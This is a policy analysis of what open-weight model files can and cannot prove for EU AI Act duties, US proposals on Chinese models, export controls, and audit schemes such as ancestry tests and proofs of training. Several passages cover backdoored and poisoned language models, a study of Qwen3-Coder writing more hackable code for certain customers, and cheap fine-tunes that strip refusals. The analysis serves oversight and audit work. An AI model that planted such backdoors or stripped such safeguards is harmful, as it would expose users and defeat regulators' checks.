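### Open-source exemptions and the training-data summary

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to document it for the AI Office or for companies that build on it. To qualify, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, they must not make money from the model and must publish its architecture, parameters and usage information. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so the exemption also depends on the compute figure that outsiders can't check.

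An auditor can confirm that the parameters are public by downloading them and running the model, but has to look at the developer's business to tell whether it makes money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that charging for commercial use under a second licence counts as monetisation. So does collecting personal data from people who download the model, unless the developer needs the data only for security.

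Ancestry tests can expose a false licensing claim when a publisher fine-tunes a restrictively licensed model and releases the result as open source. The tests can show from the weights that the released model was derived from the original, but not whether the publisher had a separate agreement with the original developer.

Providers that qualify for the exemption must still publish a summary of their training data. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes the Commission's template for this summary, in which providers identify the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains but don't have to list every document.

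An auditor can use the weights to find errors in such a summary, but not to confirm that it is accurate. If a model reproduces most of a novel and the summary lists no source that could have contained it, the auditor has reason to question the summary. If the model reproduces none of the novel, the auditor learns very little about whether the summary is accurate. Membership tests on whole collections would suit a summary organised by collection, but they need comparison documents that only the developer could have set aside.

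### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects few modifiers to reach that threshold, and the duties of those who do cover only the modification.

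A regulator needs two compute figures to apply this test and can get neither from the weights. The regulator can use the weights to identify the parent model and see which matrices changed, but not to determine how much computing power the change took.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission also offers a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, the lower figure corresponds to about 700 billion tokens of further training. An outsider who has only the weights does not know how many tokens the modifier used.

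Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the one-third rule also depends on who did the training. It applies only to downstream companies, while further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life. The further training that turned Llama 2 into Llemma, the mathematics model from the ancestry tests, used more than a third as many tokens as Llama 2's own training, which would exceed the threshold. But Meta did most of that further training when it made Code Llama from Llama 2, so only the remainder would count toward the threshold for Llemma's developers. The difference between Llemma's weights and Llama 2's combines both contributions, and an auditor could separate them only because Meta also published Code Llama.

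By the same reasoning, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably count as the same model as Kimi K3, although it scored far higher on Moonshot's exploit test. That seems sensible for deciding who is responsible, since Moonshot is the provider either way. But this classification doesn't mean that an evaluation of the July weights still applies to the October ones.

### The AI Office's power to evaluate models

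According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check a provider's compliance if the documents it has already requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which uses the text in force since 27 July 2026, adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection for sending queries) or other technical means, including source code.

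A draft of the detailed rules went further, listing model weights, internal access and the infrastructure on which the model runs, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Like any other outsider, the AI Office can already download an open-weight model without invoking Article 92. Its legal powers are more useful for getting what the developer did not publish, such as training records, earlier checkpoints and its own test results.

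Regulators have begun enforcement by questioning AI providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

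The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small has good reason to test public weights with methods that need few resources. Li and colleagues, for example, needed only one graphics processor to test which of two models descended from the other. Testing what a model can do with serious elicitation takes far more resources.

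Identifying the model inside an AI system can determine which regulator supervises the system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. If a company says it built its own model but renamed someone else's, a national authority might be the proper supervisor instead. An ancestry test could reveal the renaming if the authority can get the product's weights.

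### The House committees' report on Chinese models

Renamed models are also a central concern in the United States. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen argue that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The investigation also covered the models' data and training, possible unauthorised distillation and how companies acquire the models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

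The committees used three companies as case studies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It said that replacing one of these models could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

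Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Composer 2's weights are private, so outsiders could not compare them with the Moonshot model's weights.

In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny read, the committees don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says that none of the companies immediately answered a request for comment. It also quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who supports the committees' warning and expects companies to ignore security to save money. His comment is about the companies' incentives and adds no evidence about how the models behave.

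#### Finding 5

The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models pose growing risks as they become more capable, and that their behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Bot Mutiny describes the main evidence. Some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The US standards institute NIST and an American AI developer judged that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own. The model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after a modification that cost an estimated $4,400.

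The results on Zhipu's model are evidence of capability and weak safeguards. They don't suggest hidden behaviour, since ordinary tests found both. Safeguards on American open-weight models are weak too, as OpenAI showed when it trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Only the coding results are relevant to what ordinary evaluations may miss, and they don't establish why the difference exists. The chairmen's further claim that companies import the influence of developers who increasingly answer to Beijing is an inference about motives and control, which a weight file can't confirm.

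The $4,400 figure also shows a gap in the EU's one-third guideline. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that sum buys about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is about a thousand times higher. Someone could remove nearly all of a dangerous model's refusals without coming close to the compute level at which the Commission presumes a significant change. The Commission assesses significant changes case by case, so it could still argue that such a modification is significant.

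#### "Know What Is Running"

The committees put one group of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Smalley reports that the 12 recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from, an AI bill of materials (a list of the components in a product), systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

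Weights are well suited to checking a bill of materials. If a supplier lists an unmodified model, a matching hash confirms it. If the supplier lists a fine-tune, an ancestry test can confirm the parent. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, but derivatives keep recognisable traces of their base, so an auditor can compare a suspect model with base models alone. Comparing it with 500 base models, at a false-positive threshold of one in a million per comparison, would produce a false match about once in 2,000 audits. An auditor who expects the model's ancestry to be disguised would need the robust test.

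The auditor also needs the weights that the product runs, which buyers of a service such as Cursor don't receive. Nikolić and colleagues' query-based test works without the weights, but it misses some pairs of related models. A federal agency could require suppliers to hand over the weights for comparison, or to let an independent laboratory compare them on the supplier's premises.

A ban on "Chinese-developed" models needs a definition of the term as well as a test for it. DeepSeek trained some of its R1 distillations from Meta's Llama, so their weights descend from an American model although a Chinese company finished the training. An American company could also train a model from scratch on DeepSeek's answers, and ancestry tests would find no Chinese parent. The committees' concern about inherited behaviour could apply to both kinds of model.

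### Qwen3-Coder and the American customer

In October 2026 the company Hirundo published a test of the kind of behaviour that Finding 5 describes. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, explains the design:

1. Ask Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, to build a web service in which users sign up, log in and store a secret.
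2. Keep the request the same and change only the phrase that says who the code is for.
3. Run each finished app and attack it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public security benchmark. Count the app as hackable if any attack succeeds.
4. Repeat everything with a version of the model from which Hirundo has removed what it calls "CCP alignment", meaning a tendency to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

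Hirundo's team had the original model build 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. According to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, 70% of the American contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% of the Chinese contractor's. That difference of 11 percentage points is a relative increase of 19%, the figure that Arghire (2026) also reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*.

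A second flaw, which exposed all stored secrets to anyone with an account, was 28% more common in apps for a group campaigning for democracy in Hong Kong. When the team added an instruction to write secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer, but this comparison used only 70 apps per prompt. In the modified model, all three gaps disappeared.

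#### How strong the evidence is

If all 190 apps for each contractor ran, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 21 percentage points, and the p-value is about 0.02. That would be reasonable evidence from a single planned comparison, but the team measured two outcomes for several customers. Six independent comparisons with no real effects would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one result this strong.

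Earlier studies make pure chance a less likely explanation. Luria reports that the security company CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 27.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the request mentioned Tibet, and in 19% when it didn't. The consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three of them produced more security flaws when the prompt named the US government as the customer. Booz Allen measured a 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder, while Hirundo measured 19%. Hirundo counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a running app, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

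Luria claims that the study proves the vulnerability is in the weights. This is right in the narrow sense that Hirundo ran the model itself, so no outside hosting service could have tampered with the answers. But everything a locally run model does comes from its weights together with its prompt, and running it locally doesn't show where in the weights the vulnerability is or how it got there.

The disappearance of the gap could be due to chance. Even if the modified model had a gap of exactly zero, with the same number of apps and similar variation, the change from 11 points to zero would have a p-value of about 0.11. Hirundo also sells the service that it credits with the improvement.

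Most of the insecurity has nothing to do with the customer's nationality, since even the Chinese contractor got a hackable app 59% of the time. American models write a lot of insecure code too. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four leading American models in which only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. In Veracode's own security test (2026), AI models had an average pass rate of 62%, and the best model's was 73%. These tests use different tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

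#### Why the gap need not be a backdoor

The Hirundo study measured a difference in behaviour that could have several ordinary causes, without anyone having planted it. A model learns from public code and documents, and the ones that mention American customers may differ from the ones that mention Chinese customers in programming style, software libraries or age. The model could then use different templates, with different weaknesses, depending on the customer's nationality.

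Political training could also have side effects. A developer who trains a model to be guarded about Beijing's opponents may unintentionally make it do worse work for them. This would fit the result for the Hong Kong group, and it would come from the developer's choices without being sabotage. The "natural" backdoors that TrojAI's testers found were also accidental.

The pattern also looks unlike most planted backdoors in the experiments above, which typically worked more than 90% of the time with the trigger and rarely without it. An 11-point shift in a failure that is already common would be an unreliable form of sabotage. A careful saboteur might still prefer a small shift because it is easier to deny, so the size of the effect can't rule out intent.

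Published weights let other researchers narrow down the explanations. They could build 1,000 apps per contractor, which would reduce the margin of error to about 4 points, and give the same prompts to American and European models. If those models showed the same gap, Chinese political training would be an unlikely cause. Reading the weights would probably help less, because Khilar's method tends to miss common words and "US" is a very common one. To establish that somebody planted the difference, investigators would need evidence from the training data, such as examples that pair American customers with insecure code, or from the developer's internal records.

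A company that uses the code may not care what caused a security hole, because its app is just as exposed whether the hole was deliberate or came from a bias in the training data. For procurement, a regulator could therefore limit how much the security of the code may differ between customers and leave the question of intent to investigators.

### Export controls and licences

Export controls have to identify what they cover. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Anthropic could do this because it ran the models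 on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't disable the copies others have downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

If a developer must get a licence before publishing a model, whoever grants the licence must judge what the model could do after release, but nobody has to recognise copies of it. The biology scores of gpt-oss before and after OpenAI removed its refusals show how misleading an ordinary test can be before release.

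After a model is published, enforcement depends on recognising it when someone else has it. Hashes and ancestry tests can identify copies and modified versions if investigators obtain the weights, but they can't identify distilled models. Investigators can therefore test whether a model is a derivative if the rule defines derivatives as models with inherited weights. If the definition includes any model that reproduces the original's abilities, they will also need query logs or training records.

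The Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions, raises the same problem. Zhipu is already on it, but Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of October 2026, the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation. Zhou sees Washington relying instead on technical defences, procurement bans and domestic competition. The House committees' evidence on distillation comes mainly from a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Outsiders can't check the advisory's conclusions by examining the released models.

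Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. If publishers have a right to contest a licensing decision, they can do so much more easily when it rests on a hash or an ancestry test, which they can recalculate, than when it rests on a classifier's score based on a private collection of backdoored models.

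### Which duties the weights can settle

| Duty or proposal | Fact it depends on | Do the weights settle it? | What else a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: systemic-risk presumption | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | No, except to make it implausible for very small models | Token counts, chip and run records |
| EU: open-source exemption | Public parameters and architecture, open licence, no monetisation, no systemic risk | Only that the parameters are public and work | Licence terms, business records, compute figure |
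| EU: training-data summary | Which data the developer used | No, though memorised text can contradict it | The data, or records of it |
| EU: duties of modifiers | Compute used for the change, relative to the original | No, but they can identify the parent and what changed | Both developers' compute figures |
| EU: evaluation of systemic risk | What the model can do | Running it proves some abilities but sets no upper limit | An assumed attacker's budget, elicitation, later retests |
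| US proposal: AI bill of materials | Which models a product contains | Usually, by hash or ancestry test | The product's own weights and a library of base models |
| US proposal: ban on Chinese models in federal work | Who developed the model | Partly, because they show inherited weights but not distillation | A legal definition, training records |
| US proposal: systematic evaluation of Chinese models | Whether behaviour changes with the topic or customer | Only by running the model | Matched prompts, large samples, models from other countries |
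| Export licence covering derivatives | Descent from a controlled model | Usually for inherited weights, not for distillation | Access to the suspect's weights, query logs |

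## Proposals for auditing open-weight releases

Most of the legal duties above depend on facts that only the developer can document. To address this, researchers and policy groups have proposed making outside inspection more informative, requiring developers to include evidence with a release, or limiting which weights developers publish.

### What access to the weights adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. If auditors can only send prompts, their results depend on which prompts they think of, and a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers without correcting the underlying flaw. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, alter its internal activity, and fine-tune it to see which abilities return.

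One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor with query access can only check the model's answers for pandering. An auditor with the weights can also test whether a classifier can identify, from the model's internal activity, whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a set of neutral answers, though another classifier might still find the information.

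Casper and colleagues also say that auditors need the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests, which they call "outside-the-box" access. These help auditors trace a fault to a dataset or a decision, and can save them weeks of work choosing settings for a fine-tuning test. They describe access as "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", even when it includes the weights and thorough records. Auditors may lack independence, and a poor audit can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

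An open-weight release gives auditors everything on the technical half of this list but often nothing else on it. For open-weight models, the argument therefore mainly supports opening the developer's records. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to protect trade secrets that would suit such records. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or write their analysis using mock data and have the developer run it on the real data. With the second method, auditors would still need proof that the developer used the real data.

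### Screening by model hubs

Sites that host models (hubs) could check every upload. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats hubs as the natural place for controls after release, because users no longer have to go through the developer to use the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that hubs already struggle to find and remove models that break the hubs' content rules.

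Scanning files for malicious code is the easiest part of an audit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Guardian, a commercial scanner connected to Hugging Face, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models, but it gives no error rates. Siddiq and colleagues found that Hugging Face's scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs when models load.

Screening for dangerous behaviour would produce many more false alarms. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Hurtado's static test has a detection rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 11%. If a hub hosted 500,000 fine-tunes and 5,000 of them had their refusals removed, the test would flag 3,600 of those and about 54,000 others. About 94% of the flagged models would be false alarms. Also running every model would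 not reduce the number of false alarms.

A false flag mostly harms the publisher and people who built products on a model that the hub then removes. The hub loses little by removing a harmless model, so it may remove too many if it is liable for the harmful ones. It would be fairer to use a flag only to start a further test or a private enquiry. The hub could reserve public warnings for findings that the publisher can reproduce, such as a working trigger.

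### Registries of model descent

A registry would record which earlier model each release came from. If someone found a flaw in a base model, the hub could then warn users of the models derived from it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when people upload modified copies. The registry could also restore these lost licence terms.

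Ancestry tests have low enough error rates to screen a whole model hub, but only if the hub sets a very strict threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025. If every pair could be compared, there would be about two trillion comparisons, and a false positive rate of one in a million would produce about two million false links. Comparing each model with only 500 known base models would cut that to about 1,000. A p-value threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ would make even one false link unlikely, and it would still detect the related models in Zhu and colleagues' main tests, which had p-values far below that.

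That calculation applies only to the exact test, not to the robust one needed for disguised copies. Casper and colleagues list other gaps, including models merged from several parents, distilled models, and how much each parent contributed. Since it is less certain which model came from the other than that the two are linked, a registry should record that they share weights and leave the direction open unless there is other evidence, such as upload dates.

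A false entry would amount to an accusation of copying. Upstage had to open its training records to clear itself of such an accusation. A registry could avoid some false accusations by showing publishers the calculation and giving them time to respond before it posts an entry.

Developers could also build a watermark into the weights to make a model's outputs traceable. Casper and colleagues report that current versions of such watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or pruning (removing some of the weights). Ancestry tests still work after ordinary fine-tuning and don't require the developer to prepare anything.

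### Independent certification

A certifier would test a release and sign a statement about it. The best argument for certification is that developers report little themselves. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading organisations. Six mentioned filtering training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with tests against deliberate tampering. None mentioned staged release, methods for tracing copies, or safeguards trained to resist tampering. Developers may have done more than they documented.

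Self-reported results can also be too favourable. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who propose tamper-resistant safeguards often report that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other teams attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

A certifier could safely sign a statement that particular files match a hash, that the model descends from a named base, or that a team with a stated budget failed to make it do a specific thing. It couldn't certify that the model has no backdoor or state the upper limit of its capabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner and Bulut's audit each missed more than one in ten backdoors, even of the main kind they were tested against.

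In certification, wrongly passing a model is a greater concern than wrongly accusing a developer, which is usually the main worry. A developer wrongly refused a certificate can appeal, whereas users of a wrongly certified model have no warning. A useful certificate would therefore state the kinds of backdoor tested for, the attacker's assumed budget and an expiry date. Casper and colleagues (2024) similarly call for auditors to disclose their access and methods.

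### Lineage records and retained checkpoints

A developer could sign a statement that names the parent model, the data and the type of training used. An ancestry test can then expose a false claim about the parent if the true parent is public. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't confirm its contents.

Retained checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, make tests for training data and for a distilled model's teacher much more reliable. They also let a verifier repeat short stretches of training. The copies need only modest storage, since 100 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 14 terabytes at 16 bits, but repeating a stretch exactly also requires the saved state of the optimiser.

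### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a protocol by which a developer can convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. It builds on proof of learning, an earlier scheme for settling who owns a model, which attackers had managed to fool with forged records. The protocol has six steps:

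1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes, together with a short number of its choice, into a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model, saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data, and gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints.
3. The verifier recomputes the seed, checks the starting weights against it, and checks that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
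4. For every segment, the verifier takes about 1% of the data and tests whether the model had just learned it.
5. The verifier lists segments that look suspicious, for example because the weights moved unusually far, and adds a few at random.
6. The verifier repeats the training for the listed segments and checks that the results are close to the reported checkpoints. They needn't match exactly, because of rounding differences between runs.

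The seed stops a developer from inventing a suitable dataset afterwards, because changing a single bit of the data would change the starting weights and the entire order of the data. The seed should also block backdoors like Goldwasser and colleagues', which depend on an attacker choosing the random numbers.

Step 4 relies on the fact that models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

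memorisation(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d

Some invented numbers show the pattern for a passage that the developer did use:

| | Before the segment | After the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on held-out text | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Error on the passage | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Memorisation | 0.0 | 0.3 |

If the developer skipped the passage, the jump from 0.0 to 0.3 should be missing. The verifier can also estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped. For example, if 10% of held-out passages have a jump below a certain level, and 4% of the claimed training passages do too, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the segment.

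These tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting the repeated segments. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, they detected checkpoints spliced together from two runs and could distinguish an honestly reported segment from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data. The same memorisation pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones.

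Secret additions to the training data are much harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for text it has never seen. In the experiments, large additions made the weights move further than usual, but even the smallest added about 25 million tokens of computer code, increasing a segment by 5%. Lelle needed only about 23 poisoned examples to plant a reliable backdoor in a fine-tune. Choi and colleagues accept that the protocol can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Repeating randomly chosen segments of a run helps little if only one is bad. A verifier that repeats five of 100 segments has a 5% chance of picking the bad one. If 20 are bad, the chance of picking at least one is 68%.

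The protocol is better suited to checking training compute. A developer that trained on 24 trillion tokens and reported 15 trillion would have to hide 9 trillion tokens, or 60% of the declared amount, and the tests can detect large additions. However, the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data isn't known in advance. The developer also has to trust the verifier with confidential data.

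### What replaced the 2023 protocol

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) criticises the 2023 approach as weak against added data, because evidence that a model learned the declared text doesn't show that it learned nothing else. The paper's system records every update during training. Each entry contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, plus hashes of the data and the optimiser's state. The software signs the entries and chains them together so that nobody can alter one later, and it picks random updates to repeat exactly.

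The fingerprint is a projection of the weights onto a small set of fixed directions. A dishonest update must either change the fingerprint or alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch by repetition. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It increased the largest model's training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

When weights are published, an outsider can calculate their fingerprint and check that the record leads to that model. If the training data stays private, Liu and Sharma claim protection only against undeclared data. If the data is public, an outsider can also use the record to expose false claims about what the developer left out.

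The fast version of the system depends on an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. This is a strong assumption when the developer is a large company with skilled engineers and a reason to cheat. A developer also can't create such a record for a model it has already trained.

Other researchers are still developing ways to verify training. *OVIG* (2026), for example, proposes using gradient signals. Casper and colleagues expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if they become practical. That may be too pessimistic about compute thresholds, since a verified token count would largely establish whether a model had crossed one.

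### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, apply this to training:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each item of training data, a kind of sealed hash that fixes the item without revealing it.
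2. Public random numbers determine the order of the data.
3. For every batch, the developer produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed data.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a question as a program, such as one that searches the data for a particular book. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof.

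For an open-weight model, the developer would need to keep only the training data secret and could show that the published weights match the commitment. A rights holder could then get a definite answer that their work was not in the training data, which no membership test can provide. That answer would depend on the program used to search the data, however, and a program that looks only for exact copies would miss a lightly edited one.

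The main obstacle is the time and money needed to produce the proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues audited a small recommender system for $10 and an image classifier for $108. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training image took between 47 seconds and 5½ minutes, depending on numerical precision. Liu and Sharma cite a later system that takes just under a second per update for 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would need almost two hours per update, and a million updates would take more than 200 years on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient proof for large language models.

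Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't protect against poisoned data. If the committed dataset contains 23 poisoned examples, every proof will still be valid. An auditor could search the data for a trigger only if they already knew what it was.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable, but developers would offer riskier ones only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data, or in a closed test environment without releasing the weights. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds.

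The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three zones. Green models get a full release, yellow models get a staged or restricted release, and red models are not released until they have been reassessed. Its thresholds are stricter than those for a closed model of equal ability, because the developer loses control of published weights. Z.AI gave access to GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group of users before publishing the weights.

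Safety is difficult to demonstrate. According to the framework, simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract. But Kimi K3's later improvement shows how quickly such a result can become outdated, so a developer can only show that a model is acceptable for an assumed attacker, budget and date. The framework recommends new tests after major changes, but the developer cannot recall the weights if a test after full release gives a bad result.

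Supporters can answer that an imperfect test is most valuable just before an irreversible step. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. These are good reasons to delay releasing the most capable models, even if nobody can calculate a safe limit. They are less convincing if other developers ignore the tiers, and Özcan and colleagues themselves describe one company withholding a model for safety reasons while another releases a comparable one.

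The middle tiers also lack good technical support. Casper and colleagues explain that a developer could keep part of a model on its own server, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypted models are practical only up to tens of millions of parameters. For now, developers who restrict a release mostly have to trust approved users not to leak the files.

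### Duties for developers, modifiers and hosts

Released weights don't include the developer's internal controls, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also assigns duties to those who adapt, host or build on a model. It leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

Comparing weights can help an auditor work out who is responsible for a change to a model that several parties have modified. If every version is available, the auditor can subtract each version's weights from the next and find the step at which, for example, a low-rank edit removed the model's refusals. If an intermediate version is missing, the auditor sees only the combined change. Even when the auditor finds the step, the account that uploaded that version to a hosting site may not identify a person.

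Small modifiers could reasonably object that they can't meet the same standards as large developers. According to the framework, fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, so a modifier might breach a duty without knowing it. Hosts could reduce this burden by running a standard refusal test on each upload and sending the result to the publisher. Testing every model would take computing power, but it would measure refusal behaviour directly and wouldn't require a judgement about intent.

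### The case against restriction

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without a supervised alternative pushes their use into places that nobody monitors. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people evading restrictions on chips and workplace software, but they don't measure what happens to outside scrutiny when a developer keeps its weights private.

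If Alibaba had offered Qwen3-Coder only as an online service, Hirundo could not have modified the model or ruled out interference by the host. Ancestry tests and weight comparisons would have been impossible too. But public access also made the mistaken accusation against Upstage possible.

Those who favour restricting weight releases can reply that outside scrutiny doesn't require publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues (2024) describe an interface that would let approved auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. They also warn that developers have strong incentives to limit such access unless the law requires it. Approved auditors would therefore need a legal right of access to do what anyone can do with downloaded weights.

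Gomes proposes building controls into chips instead. Secure hardware could sign a record of large training runs and confirm that a model used less than a given amount of compute, without revealing how the developer trained it. The record would give regulators a figure for training compute, which they can't get from weights. Gomes concedes that older chips would stay outside the system for years, and that it would depend on a handful of manufacturers. He also proposes that the most capable models run only as authorised copies, to prevent unauthorised duplication. People could no longer freely copy and run these models, so for frontier systems his plan comes close to the restriction he opposes.
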